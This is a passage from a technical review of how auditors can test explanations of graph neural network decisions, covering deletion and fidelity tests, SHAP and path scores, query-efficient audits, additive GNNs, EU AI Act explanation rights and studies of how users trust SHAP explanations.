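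*PROVEX* (2025) applies the deletion test to a GNN that detects computer intrusions from a graph of programs, files and network addresses. The researchers deleted one edge at a time and reran the detector after each deletion. Deleting the edge from nginx, a web server, to bash, a command shell, lowered the anomaly score by 78 percent and removed the alert. Deleting either of two edges leading out of bash also removed the alert, lowering the score by 52 percent in one case and 41 percent in the other. Deleting either of two edges that the explainer had rated unimportant changed the score by 3 percent or less.

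Each of the first three edges was therefore necessary for the alert. Their separate effects add up to 171 percent of the score, which suggests that the detector used them in combination. Deleting them in pairs would show how they interact.

Deleting one route at a time can mislead an auditor when there are many routes. If any one of five routes is enough, deleting each in turn never changes the score, and the auditor might conclude that none of them matters. It is safer to keep deleting routes until the decision changes, and to test each route on its own. The payment routes also overlap, so the auditor cannot delete F→H→A→T alone and has to combine several runs, as in the interaction above.

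### Patterns across cases

An auditor can look for patterns by averaging feature scores over many cases or by counting the meta-paths in the explanations. A meta-path is a pattern of node and edge types that many paths share. For example, a reported account pays a hub, the hub makes a card payment to another account, and that account pays the flagged one.

Suppose a company has 100 flagged accounts, each in a network like T's. Fraud reports and chargebacks each have an average score of 0.5 in both models. If the auditor instead counts the accounts where a walk of the type just described has a positive score, the count is 100 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. The count must use walk scores because the data contains paths of this type for all 100 accounts, whichever model the company uses.

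Averaging a feature's effect over all customers can hide it. If a feature raises the score by 0.4 for half the customers and lowers it by 0.4 for the rest, its average effect is 0. Averaging the absolute values, as GRAFT does, gives 0.4 but loses the direction, so the auditor cannot tell which customers the feature harmed. Averaging separately for each group of customers avoids both problems.

An auditor also learns little from feature averages when a model relies mainly on connections. The GRAFT experiments measured how much of its accuracy a model kept when it could use only the 20 top-ranked features. One GNN kept 90 percent on a network of computer science authors, while another kept only 20 percent on a network of Wikipedia pages, which the paper attributes to the model's reliance on structure.

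A single account can dominate a count of meta-paths. If one account behind a busy hub has 1,000 routes of some type and 99 other accounts have one each, the first account supplies 91 percent of the total. Counting accounts instead of routes prevents this. A meta-path may also be common among flagged accounts only because it is common everywhere, so the auditor needs the same count for accounts that the model did not flag.

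*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) points out that for some classifiers, combining local explanations may not produce an informative account of the model. This can happen when each explanation is a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. Suppose a model approves a group of accounts only if every account in it has passed an identity check. A single checked account also satisfies this rule, so it could be the explanation for every approval. Even a thousand such explanations would not show that the model requires all the accounts to pass.

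Some GNNs learn typical patterns for each class during training, but these patterns can be unreliable too. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) used masking to test two such models, ProtGNN and PGIB, and judged their class-level explanations unfaithful. Explanation quality may also differ between demographic groups, a question that *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls understudied for GNNs. If explanations were less accurate for a small group of customers, patterns affecting that group would be harder to detect.

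A pattern may also disappear when the company retrains its model. The GRAFT researchers trained each GNN five times with different starting weights and data splits, then compared the lists of the 20 most important features. The average overlap was roughly 5 to 12 features out of 20, depending on the dataset. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis after retraining.

### How many queries an audit needs

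Explanations can also reduce the number of cases an auditor has to examine. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies audits in which a company keeps its model secret. The auditor submits cases, and the company returns a decision and an explanation for each. The aim is to find out whether changing only one feature, such as gender, can change a decision.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in 1 percent of pairs, the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one where the decision changes.

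An auditor needs only one counterfactual explanation to check whether a linear classifier uses a feature such as gender. The explanation here is the nearest possible case that gets the opposite decision. The shortest line to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the difference between the original case and the counterfactual is proportional to the model's weights. If both cases have the same value for gender, its weight is 0.

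Yadav and colleagues did not test SHAP, but for a linear model the same conclusion follows from its formula. With a fixed baseline $x'$, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. A single case is enough if its value for the feature differs from the baseline.

Anchor explanations, which give a range of feature values that all lead to the same decision, were less decisive. In the worst case, an auditor learns nothing from them beyond the decision itself. But in an experiment on income data, an auditor with typical anchors needed less than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights.

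Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees, where the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision, not a route through a graph. If the feature appears in the path, the search ends. If not, the auditor changes a feature that the path did test, so that the next case follows another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. The averages over 1,000 runs were much lower, as these results for trees with a maximum depth of 15 show:

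| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These figures measure how quickly an auditor finds a feature that the tree uses, and every tree in the experiment used the feature. Proving that a tree never uses a feature would take longer, because the auditor would have to explore every branch. A path shows only that the tree tested the feature. If both outcomes of a test for gender lead to refusal, gender appears in the path but makes no difference to the decision.

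The savings may not carry over to GNNs, which can have curved decision boundaries and which use connections as well as features. But an auditor can still use the search strategy. After each explanation, the auditor can alter the evidence that supported the decision and see what the model uses instead.

This all assumes the company is honest. If it takes both decisions and explanations from a different model, the auditor cannot detect the substitution from the answers, and a trusted third party may have to hold the real model. If only the explanations are in doubt, checking them can take more samples than they save. Verifying an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while random testing for an effect that occurs in 1 percent of pairs takes on the order of hundreds. Yadav and colleagues therefore prefer random testing to anchors when a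 company is likely to lie.

### Classifiers that are additive by design

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a model that is easier to audit. *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (2024) introduced GNAN, which learns a separate function for each feature and adds up the results across nodes, with weights that depend on distance. An auditor can plot the function for a forbidden attribute. If it is zero everywhere, the model never uses that attribute directly for any customer, which no number of local explanations could prove. The model could still use other features as proxies for the attribute.

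Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, extended this design to nodes described by long text embeddings. Their model, M-GNAN, is not a stand-alone classifier. It encodes part of a biomedical knowledge graph for a language model that answers questions. In its graph-level form, node $j$ contributes

$$f(x_j)\,\sum_{i} \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right)$$

where $f$ is a learned function of the node's features, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$, $n_i(d_{ij})$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$, and $\rho$ is a learned weighting function. The contributions add up exactly to the score before the final activation. Unlike GNAN's relevance scores, they group the terms by the node that supplies the evidence, so a node with $f(x_j) = 0$ gets 0.

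How much accuracy M-GNAN lost depended on how far the system searched. When the system retrieved nodes one step from its starting points, its first answer was correct for 28.5 percent of questions with M-GNAN and 29.7 percent with the best ordinary GNN. When it searched up to three steps, M-GNAN scored 29.3 percent, similar to two ordinary GNNs but below GIN, a more expressive type, which scored 34.1 percent. The comparison covers one dataset and has no error bars.

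The exact scores did not identify which nodes could be removed without reducing accuracy. When Kor Sade and colleagues kept only the 25 highest-scoring nodes in the text given to the language model, accuracy in the three-step search fell from 29.3 to 21.2 percent. They attribute the drop to the removal of low-scoring nodes that connect the important ones. This is plausible, but the experiment also removed all the other low-scoring nodes, so it did not isolate the effect of the connecting ones. M-GNAN's scores also describe only the graph encoder, so they cannot show how the language model used the text.

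Additive models are easier to audit partly because they can represent less. In both GNAN and M-GNAN, F's effect on T depends on F's features and on distances, but not on the route. If H's payment to A disappeared, F would still be three steps from T through B, and T's score would not change. Neither payment model behaves this way, so GNAN could not reproduce either. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give a similar example of two six-node graphs that have the same pattern of distances, though only one contains triangles. GNAN gives both graphs the same score if the nodes have the same features.

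M-GNAN also limits audits of discrimination because it treats a node's whole text embedding as one unit. An auditor can see how much each node contributed but cannot plot a separate function for gender or nationality.

### What reasons the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" (European Commission, *Article 86*). The organisation that used the AI system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions. The Act's amended timetable does not list Article 86 among its exceptions, so the right has applied since 2 August 2026 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional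 provisions*). However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 under the amended *Article 113*, so it is unclear how far people can rely on the right before then. Annex III includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so Article 86 may not cover the frozen account. In the United States, Regulation B already requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Ranked feature scores are closer to this format than a set of routes, but neither law prescribes SHAP or any other method.

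## Tests of whether explanations match the model

A lender that gives a customer the top-ranked features as reasons for a refusal assumes that the ranking matches what its model did. Most tests of this assumption change the parts of the graph that the explanation marks as important, rerun the model and measure how much the output changes.

### The standard tests

A deletion test removes edges, nodes or features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion test adds the same items in the same order to an empty graph, and the output should rise quickly.

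Some explanations are a single piece $E$ of the graph $G$ rather than a ranking. For these, researchers use two fidelity measures, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the original class:

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = p(G) - p(G \setminus E), \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = p(G) - p(E)$$

A high $\text{Fid}^{+}$ means that the prediction needed $E$. A $\text{Fid}^{-}$ near zero means that $E$ alone is sufficient to produce it. The two can disagree, as they do for two paths in Model 1 of the payment network, with T's score in place of the probability:

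| Explanation | Evidence carried | Fid⁺ (higher is better) | Fid⁻ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F→H→A→T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F→H→B→T | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As in the GRAPHSHAP example, deleting F→H→B→T breaks both routes that carry evidence. An auditor who relied only on deletion would therefore prefer this path, even though it carries no evidence itself. Running the model on the path alone reveals the mistake, because the score is 0.

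Sparsity is the share of the graph that an explanation leaves out, $1 - |E|/|G|$. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) excludes it from its metrics because it rewards small explanations even when they omit something important. Size still matters when comparing methods, since a larger piece of the graph usually preserves more of the prediction.

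Stability measures whether an explainer gives the same answer twice. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, run an explainer twice on the same input, scale each list of edge scores to a length of 1, and compute

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert$$

Identical lists get 1, but two lists of non-negative scores with no edge in common still get 0.29, so a value of 0.8 indicates less agreement than it might seem to. A stable method can also be wrong. For example, a method that gave every edge the same score would be perfectly stable but wouldn't help an auditor see which edges mattered more to the model.

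The last standard test plants a motif $M$ that determines the label, trains a model, and checks whether the explanation $E$ recovers the motif. A common measure of recovery is the overlap $|E \cap M| / |E \cup M|$.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Deleting edges can produce a graph unlike any in the training data. Suppose every account in the training data received at least one payment. If an auditor deletes both payments to T, a nonlinear model may give a strange score simply because it was never trained on accounts without incoming payments. The change in the score then reflects both the lost evidence and the effect of giving the model an unfamiliar graph.

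*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (Jiang, Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect can be large. The study tested HAN, a GNN that processes each meta-path separately and then combines the results with learned attention weights, and HAN-GCN, a variant with simpler message passing. The researchers kept only the top-ranked nodes around each target, then compared the original model's accuracy on these reduced graphs with that of a new model trained on them. On IMDB, a film dataset, HAN-GCN's accuracy fell clearly, but retraining recovered most of the loss and sometimes exceeded the original accuracy, so the reduced graphs still held the information needed for the task. For HAN on ACM, a dataset of research papers, the original model performed well on the reduced graphs.

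Retraining on only the retained nodes avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, but the test then shows whether some model can predict the label from those nodes. An auditor needs to know what the deployed model used.

In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed an early correction to the practice of testing an explanation by running the classifier on it alone. They used a generative model to build realistic graphs around the explanation and based the evaluation on the classifier's predictions for those graphs. The result depends on the generator, which may produce unrealistic graphs or add evidence that isn't in the explanation.

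Later methods don't use a generator. Following an analysis by Zheng and colleagues (2024), Proszewska and Siddharth sample random pieces of the original graph that contain the explanation and record how often the predicted class stays the same. To test whether the explanation is necessary, they sample pieces that lack at least part of it and record how often the class changes. Most of these pieces resemble the original graph more than the bare explanation does.

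*NICE* (2026) replaces masking with noise. In its experiments on the R-Count dataset, masking barely distinguished a correct explanation from a random one, degrading the prediction by 0.57 and 0.59 respectively on a normalised scale. With noise, the figures were 0.02 and 0.04. On a second dataset, R-Max, noise degraded the prediction by 0.14 for the correct explanation and 0.13 for the random one, so it did not separate the two. Noise disturbed the model less than masking on both datasets.

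When a deletion could really happen, it matters less that the resulting graph is unlike the training data. For example, if a payment may turn out to be a booking error, the auditor wants to know the model's score without it.

### Patterns the model did not need

Planting a motif has a different weakness, because a model can learn the task without using the whole motif. In BA-2motifs, a popular artificial dataset, half the graphs contain a ring of five nodes and the other half a "house", the same ring with one extra edge. A model could classify every graph by detecting the triangle that the extra edge creates. A faithful explanation would then show only the triangle, and it would score lower on the test for omitting the rest of the house. *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) is about the problems with such tests.

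On this dataset, Proszewska and Siddharth trained GIN, a standard GNN, to an accuracy of 99.6 percent. The best of three explainers reached an average overlap of only 0.50 with the planted motifs. The overlap does not show whether the explainer failed or GIN needed only part of each motif.

*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly, 2026) runs a more realistic version of this test on physics classifiers that identify which particle produced a jet, a spray of particles in a collider. Each node of the graph represents one particle splitting into two. Because the collisions are simulated, the researchers can trace which splittings descend from, for example, the decay of a top quark, and use those nodes as the correct explanation. They applied GNNExplainer, GNNShap and GradCAM, a gradient method that scores nodes, to three classifiers.

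The importance scores correlated with quantities that physicists already use to tell jets apart, and the correlation shifted with the jets' momentum as theory predicts. This suggests that the classifiers learned some of the known physics. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because a classifier could also exploit quirks of the simulation, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the theory. Some of these networks rebuild the graph's edges in every layer from the current node states. Patel and Ganguly froze those edges before running GNNExplainer, so its scores leave out any effect a node has by changing which nodes are connected.

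### A benchmark without planted answers

Nerini and colleagues avoid planted motifs and compare each explanation only with the model's behaviour. Their main measure, pertinence, compares a deletion test with random deletions:

$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\,C_{\text{del}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\,\right]$$

Here $C_{\text{del}}(k)$ is the output after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring edges, and $C_{\text{rand}}(k)$ is the output after deleting $k$ edges at random. The result is the share of steps at which $C_{\text{del}}(k)$ is lower than $C_{\text{rand}}(k)$, averaged over many random orders. The number of steps, $K$, is the number of deletions needed to change the prediction, capped at 100. For features, the test replaces values with those from a typical case with a different prediction.

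They tested eight explainers on five datasets, with node and link tasks on each, and produced about two million explanations. These are the average pertinence scores for six of the explainers on the classification tasks:

| Explainer | Nodes: features | Nodes: edges | Links: features | Links: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
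| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Saliency uses only the size of the gradient, whereas Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Input × Gradient matched or beat nearly all the other methods and took less than 0.03 seconds per explanation. GNNExplainer ranked features well but was barely better than chance on edges. GraphMask came last, although its edge scores, taken together, had done well in TxGNN's test.

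A ranking can score below 0.5 without being worse than random, because ties count as failures. If many different deletions affect the model in the same way, every method's score falls. Nerini and colleagues say the gradient methods lead because they have access to the model's internals, which they say GNNExplainer and GraphMask lack. This is doubtful, because GNNExplainer learns its mask by following gradients through the model and GraphMask uses the model's internal messages.

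Even with Integrated Gradients, the best method on edges, changing a node's predicted class took an average of 37 edge deletions. A short list of five edges shown to users would often contain only a small part of the edges that supported the prediction.

The benchmark cannot show whether SHAP or path-level explanations are better. None of the eight explainers it tested was a Shapley method, and the version of LRP it tested scores single inputs rather than walks. Explainers had to handle all the tasks, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These requirements ruled out GNN-LRP and SubgraphX. The researchers' own software is proprietary, which makes the results harder to repeat. They advise users to check pertinence again on their own data, with at least 50 to 100 cases at first and at least 200 before deployment.

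### SHAP scores and paths in the same test

Jiang and colleagues did put a Shapley method and a path method through the same test. They compared GNNShap with xPath, which explains predictions on typed graphs by paths, and with randomly chosen edges. Each method selected the same share of edges, and the test measured how often HAN's prediction survived when it received only those edges. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs:

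| Dataset | GNNShap | xPath | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (research papers) | 94.8 | 81.6 | 87.6 |
| DBLP (research authors) | 99.4 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| IMDB (films) | 89.2 | 63.6 | 66.2 |

GNNShap beat the random choice every time, and xPath never did. With HAN-GCN, GNNShap again beat the random choice on all three datasets, though only by 94.4 to 93.8 on DBLP, while xPath beat it on one. These results are evidence against xPath as a way of selecting edges. They are weaker evidence about paths in general, because the test treats every explanation as a set of edges and ignores which edges belong together. Jiang and colleagues note that a method that scores edges is naturally suited to a test that masks edges. In the payment network, a complete list of paths would contain the same six edges for both models, so a method could not score better on this test by telling the models apart.

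The same experiments show a risk of shortening explanations. GNNExplainer learns weights between 0 and 1, but the test keeps the highest-weighted items in full and deletes the rest. For HAN-GCN on ACM, this preserved 60.6 percent of predictions, compared with 72.4 percent for a random mask of the same kind. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor result to replacing gradual weights with a hard cutoff.

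The researchers also avoided deleting edges that several meta-paths share. HAN turns each meta-path into its own graph, so they could mask one of these graphs and leave the others intact. This separates the effects of the meta-paths cleanly, but the masked inputs may not correspond to anything that could happen, because a company that cancels a payment removes it from every meta-path that includes it.

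### Attention to meta-paths

HAN's attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, since they give the share of each meta-path in the final result. To test whether the weights reflect importance, Jiang and colleagues trained each model 100 times from different random seeds. After each run they recorded the attention to each meta-path and a separate importance score based on gradients. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two across the runs:

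| Dataset | HAN | HAN-GCN |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| DBLP | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.96 |

For HAN on DBLP, attention and importance were unrelated. HAN also applies attention to the neighbours within each meta-path, which may compensate for a low weight on the meta-path itself. HAN-GCN lacks this second mechanism, and its attention correlated strongly with importance on DBLP.

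Even a high correlation is limited evidence that attention weights identify the right meta-path. If a meta-path's attention in three runs is 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and its importance is 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, the correlation is perfect, but the attention weights are highest for the wrong meta-path in every run. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows consistency and not necessarily correctness. The gradient score is also only an estimate of importance.

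Changing the weights directly is a better test. HAN-GCN performed better on IMDB when it was forced to weight both meta-paths equally than with its learned weights, which were almost entirely on one of them. A user who read those learned weights as importance would have dismissed a meta-path that contained useful evidence. An auditor can run the same experiment on any model whose attention weights can be set by hand.

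### Single causes and pathways

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, a gene-expression study, tests whether the best explainer depends on how the evidence is arranged. This bears more directly on an auditor's choice of method. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of signal in small artificial graphs. In the first, the value of one node out of eight determined the label. In the second, a central node and its neighbours determined it together. The third used the average value of a connected group of five nodes out of twelve, which they call a pathway. The fourth, a cascade, also used five nodes out of twelve, with values that increased along a chain.

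They trained a three-layer GNN on 300 graphs of each kind and explained 20 test graphs with four methods. The table shows the percentage of total credit, ignoring signs, that each method gave to the correct nodes:

| Planted signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 27 | 65 | 65 | 17 |
| Hub and neighbours | 77 | 93 | 92 | 68 |
| Pathway | 46 | 73 | 72 | 50 |
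| Cascade | 50 | 78 | 77 | 48 |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that saliency is best for single causes, and that Integrated Gradients and LRP are better for signals spread over several nodes. The conclusion about single causes depends on the measure. Saliency ranked the correct single node first in all 20 graphs, while Integrated Gradients and LRP did so in 14. But saliency gave that node 27 percent of the credit, and the other two methods gave it 65 percent. An auditor who investigates only the top-ranked account would do better with saliency. One who wants to know how much of the evidence came from that account would learn more from Integrated Gradients or LRP.

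For pathways and cascades, a method that divided the credit equally among all twelve nodes would give 42 percent to the correct five. Saliency and GNNExplainer did little better. The study also reports how often at least one correct node appeared among the top five, but this measure is almost useless here because a random ranking would succeed 97 percent of the time.

The advantage of Integrated Gradients and LRP may come from what they measure rather than from greater faithfulness. Suppose a model adds up all twelve node values. If the five pathway nodes hold values of about 2 and the rest hold small random values, this model would classify almost every graph correctly. It is equally sensitive to every node, so saliency gives the five pathway nodes 42 percent of the credit. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies each node's sensitivity by its value. With typical noise values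 of 0.24, as in the study, it gives the pathway about 86 percent. Both results describe the model correctly, because saliency measures how the output would respond to a change in each node, while Integrated Gradients measures how much each node contributed to this particular output. The published figures resemble this pattern, though that doesn't prove that the trained networks worked this way.

The study also doesn't test path-level explanations, since all four methods scored only nodes, not walks. The labels depend only on node values, so rearranging the edges would leave every label unchanged. Even in the cascade, the label is a weighted sum of five values, and no signal has to travel along the chain. The results help an auditor choose among methods that score inputs, but comparing input scores with walk scores would require labels that depend on the route, as in the two payment models.

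### Known cancer genes as the standard

Higgins and colleagues then trained a GNN to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue from gene activity mapped onto a protein interaction network. The GNN's balanced accuracy in validation was 89.7 percent. They checked whether each method gave more credit to the neighbourhoods of four known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, than to the rest of the network.

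With Integrated Gradients, the average credit inside these neighbourhoods was 4.4 to 11.2 times the average outside. The ratio was 2.0 to 2.8 for saliency, 0.6 to 2.9 for LRP, and less than 0.3 for GNNExplainer. On AUC, where 0.5 is chance, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.26 to 0.29 for the same neighbourhoods, while saliency scored 0.56 to 0.60. With Integrated Gradients, therefore, a typical gene in the neighbourhood ranked below a typical gene elsewhere, and a few genes with very high scores raised the average. Higgins and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between local focus and overall ranking. In an audit, a high average for a group of accounts may likewise come from a few of them.

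These comparisons test plausibility. A classifier can use any difference between tumours and normal tissue to separate them, including changes caused by cancer. The genes that Integrated Gradients scored highly were mostly involved in making proteins. The study counts this against the method because making proteins is not specific to breast cancer, but the model may still have used those genes.

Under Integrated Gradients and LRP, the four cancer genes got an average credit of zero, while their neighbours got more. Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" pattern and built a score on it to find other important genes. A simpler explanation may be that the four genes were recorded at the baseline value in every sample. Both methods multiply by a node's value or its distance from the baseline, so such genes would get zero however much the model depended on them. Saliency, which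 does not multiply by the value, gave ESR1 and TP53 clearly positive scores. Checking the recorded values would show whether this explanation is right, and an auditor should make the same check before clearing an account with a score of zero.

The researchers combined the methods to improve the ranking, and weights of 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.31 for saliency worked best. BRCA1 rose from rank 900 to rank 72. The test used the same four genes that had inspired the score, and the study describes no test of the tuned weights on other genes. The combined score still favoured well-connected genes. Its rank correlation with node degree was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients alone. A similar bias in a payment network would draw attention to busy accounts.

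### Explanations from interpretable components

The self-explaining models that Azzolin and colleagues examined could make accurate predictions while giving meaningless explanations. Proszewska and Siddharth looked at different kinds of interpretable model. Their framework, AIM, has ten metrics covering agreement with planted answers, explanations of single predictions, and the general patterns a model has learned.

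They focus on graph kernel networks, which compare the neighbourhood of every node with a set of learned pattern graphs. The network adds up the similarities for each pattern and passes the totals to a small classifier. To explain a prediction, they developed SHAPExplainer, which works in two steps. It first computes a SHAP value $\phi_i$ for each pattern's total $z_i$. It then divides that value among the nodes in proportion to their similarities $S_{ji}$:

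$$w_j = \sum_i \phi_i\, \frac{S_{ji}}{z_i}$$

If a pattern has a SHAP value of 0.6 and a node's neighbourhood supplied a third of the total similarity, the node gets 0.2. Only the first step, scoring the patterns, uses Shapley values. The second step, dividing each score among the nodes, resembles the proportional division in LRP. The scores $w_j$ and the base value add up to the output, but the method then converts the scores into positive shares, so the final map no longer shows which nodes counted against the prediction.

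For GKNN, a graph kernel network, SHAPExplainer's overlap with the planted motifs in BA-2motifs was 0.49, compared with 0.20 for a standard Shapley sampling method. SHAPExplainer took 0.19 seconds and the sampling method took 23. For KerGNN, another graph kernel network, SHAPExplainer was faster than the alternatives but not clearly more accurate. All these results are optimistic because Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off between important and unimportant nodes to maximise the overlap, which an auditor who does not already know the important nodes could not do.

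Interpretable components did not ensure good explanations. On BA-2motifs, KerGNN and the prototype model ProtGNN both had an overlap of 0.33, compared with 0.51 for an ordinary GIN explained by Integrated Gradients. The researchers also altered the patterns that the interpretable models had learned and found that the explanations of single predictions often changed very little. They suggest that the models may rely on these patterns less than their designers intended. An auditor who receives a model's learned patterns as its explanation can likewise alter a pattern to see whether any decisions change.

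### Explanations that change with the model

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested GNNExplainer on a problem with a well-understood answer. They trained three types of GNN to distinguish random graphs whose edges are spread evenly across nodes from those in which a few nodes have most of the connections. The number of edges at each node is enough to tell the two apart, but the GNNs also received other structural features, such as the average degree of a node's neighbours.

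The models classified the graphs perfectly, but GNNExplainer's feature scores varied substantially with the architecture, the settings and the random seed, and often did not match the predictions of network theory. The same happened with randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and the network of US airports.

Nerini and colleagues found GNNExplainer fairly stable, with stability scores of 0.96 to 0.99, but they ran it repeatedly on the same trained model. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also changed the model. Several of their features carry overlapping information, so two models could reach perfect accuracy using different features, and faithful explanations of them ought to differ. The variation they found is a good reason not to treat one explanation as a fact about the task. Showing that GNNExplainer itself was wrong would require holding each model fixed and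 testing whether the model used the features that GNNExplainer scored highest.

The gene-expression study contains a similar warning about LRP. In the main comparison, LRP gave the single decisive node 65 percent of the credit. A second experiment on the same task compared several versions of LRP, and the version used in the main comparison gave that node only 16 percent. The first model had classified every case correctly, while the second was right 80 percent of the time. A company that retrains its model should therefore not assume that its explainer will still pass the tests it passed before.

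### How much access an auditor needs

A model's owner can make post-hoc attributions misleading without changing the decisions customers receive. Explanations computed by the owner are therefore not enough for an audit where the owner has something to hide.

An auditor who can submit altered graphs to the deployed model can run deletion tests and compute SHAP scores independently. That access is enough to find out whether cancelling a payment would change a decision. Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and walk scores also require the model's weights or gradients. With the weights, the auditor can compare several kinds of explanation for the same decision and investigate where they differ. A sample of the training data helps to show whether a test graph is unlike anything the model was trained on, and the auditor needs the training code to check whether a finding still holds after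 retraining.

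## Whether users trust SHAP explanations

An auditor with access to the model can test an explanation by changing the graph, but an analyst who decides which accounts to freeze usually sees only a score and a chart. Researchers have studied how such users respond to SHAP and similar feature scores, but mostly with clinical models or models that use tabular data. The main exception is a survey of 20 people about explanations of a GNN.

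### Three measures of trust

Stated trust is how much trust people report in a questionnaire. Acceptance of advice is how far they change their decisions to match the model's. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

To measure appropriate reliance, a study has to include wrong advice and count the responses to right and wrong advice separately. Suppose a model flags 100 accounts, and 80 of the flags are right. One reviewer accepts all 100. Another rejects 15 of the 20 wrong flags and 15 of the 80 right ones. Both make 80 correct decisions, but the first freezes the accounts of 20 innocent customers and the second freezes 5. Neither their accuracy nor their acceptance rates, which are 100 and 70 percent, show who used the model better.

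The usual argument for explanations is that they help users rely on a system appropriately. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues give the reasoning that physicians who see the context for a suggestion should be better able to reject an unsafe one.

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. All 12 rated the same reports, and no comparison group saw the predictions alone, so the survey cannot show what SHAP added. Such trust is also not always deserved, since Lakkaraju and Bastani found in *How do I fool you?* (2020) that users' trust in a model can depend on which features its explanation displays.

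### Clinicians' trust and acceptance

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine, measured stated trust and acceptance. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read short patient cases, made a decision, saw a system's advice and could then revise their decision. The advice came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. Each clinician saw six cases with each version, and the order varied between participants.

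The measure of acceptance was the weight of advice:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{initial decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial decision}}$$

If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends four and the surgeon changes the order to three, the weight is 0.5. These were the average results:

| Measure | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
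|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Stated trust (questionnaire total) | 25.75 | 28.89 | 30.98 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP without the interpretation produced about 60 percent of the total rise in trust and about half of the rise in acceptance. The two measures were correlated overall, but in the surgical departments trust rose from 25.1 to 29.0 with SHAP and to 30.9 with the interpretation, while acceptance went from 0.48 to 0.50 and then to 0.58, which was not a statistically significant change. In emergency departments, acceptance rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then to 0.83. These groups were small, so the contrast could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to use a trust questionnaire as a substitute for observing what people do.

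A high weight of advice is not necessarily good, because a clinician who fully adopts a wrong recommendation also scores 1. The experiment shows that the interpretation made the advice more persuasive, but not that it improved decisions. An interpretation can also contain medical reasoning that the model never used, which would make it more plausible than the SHAP scores but less faithful to the model.

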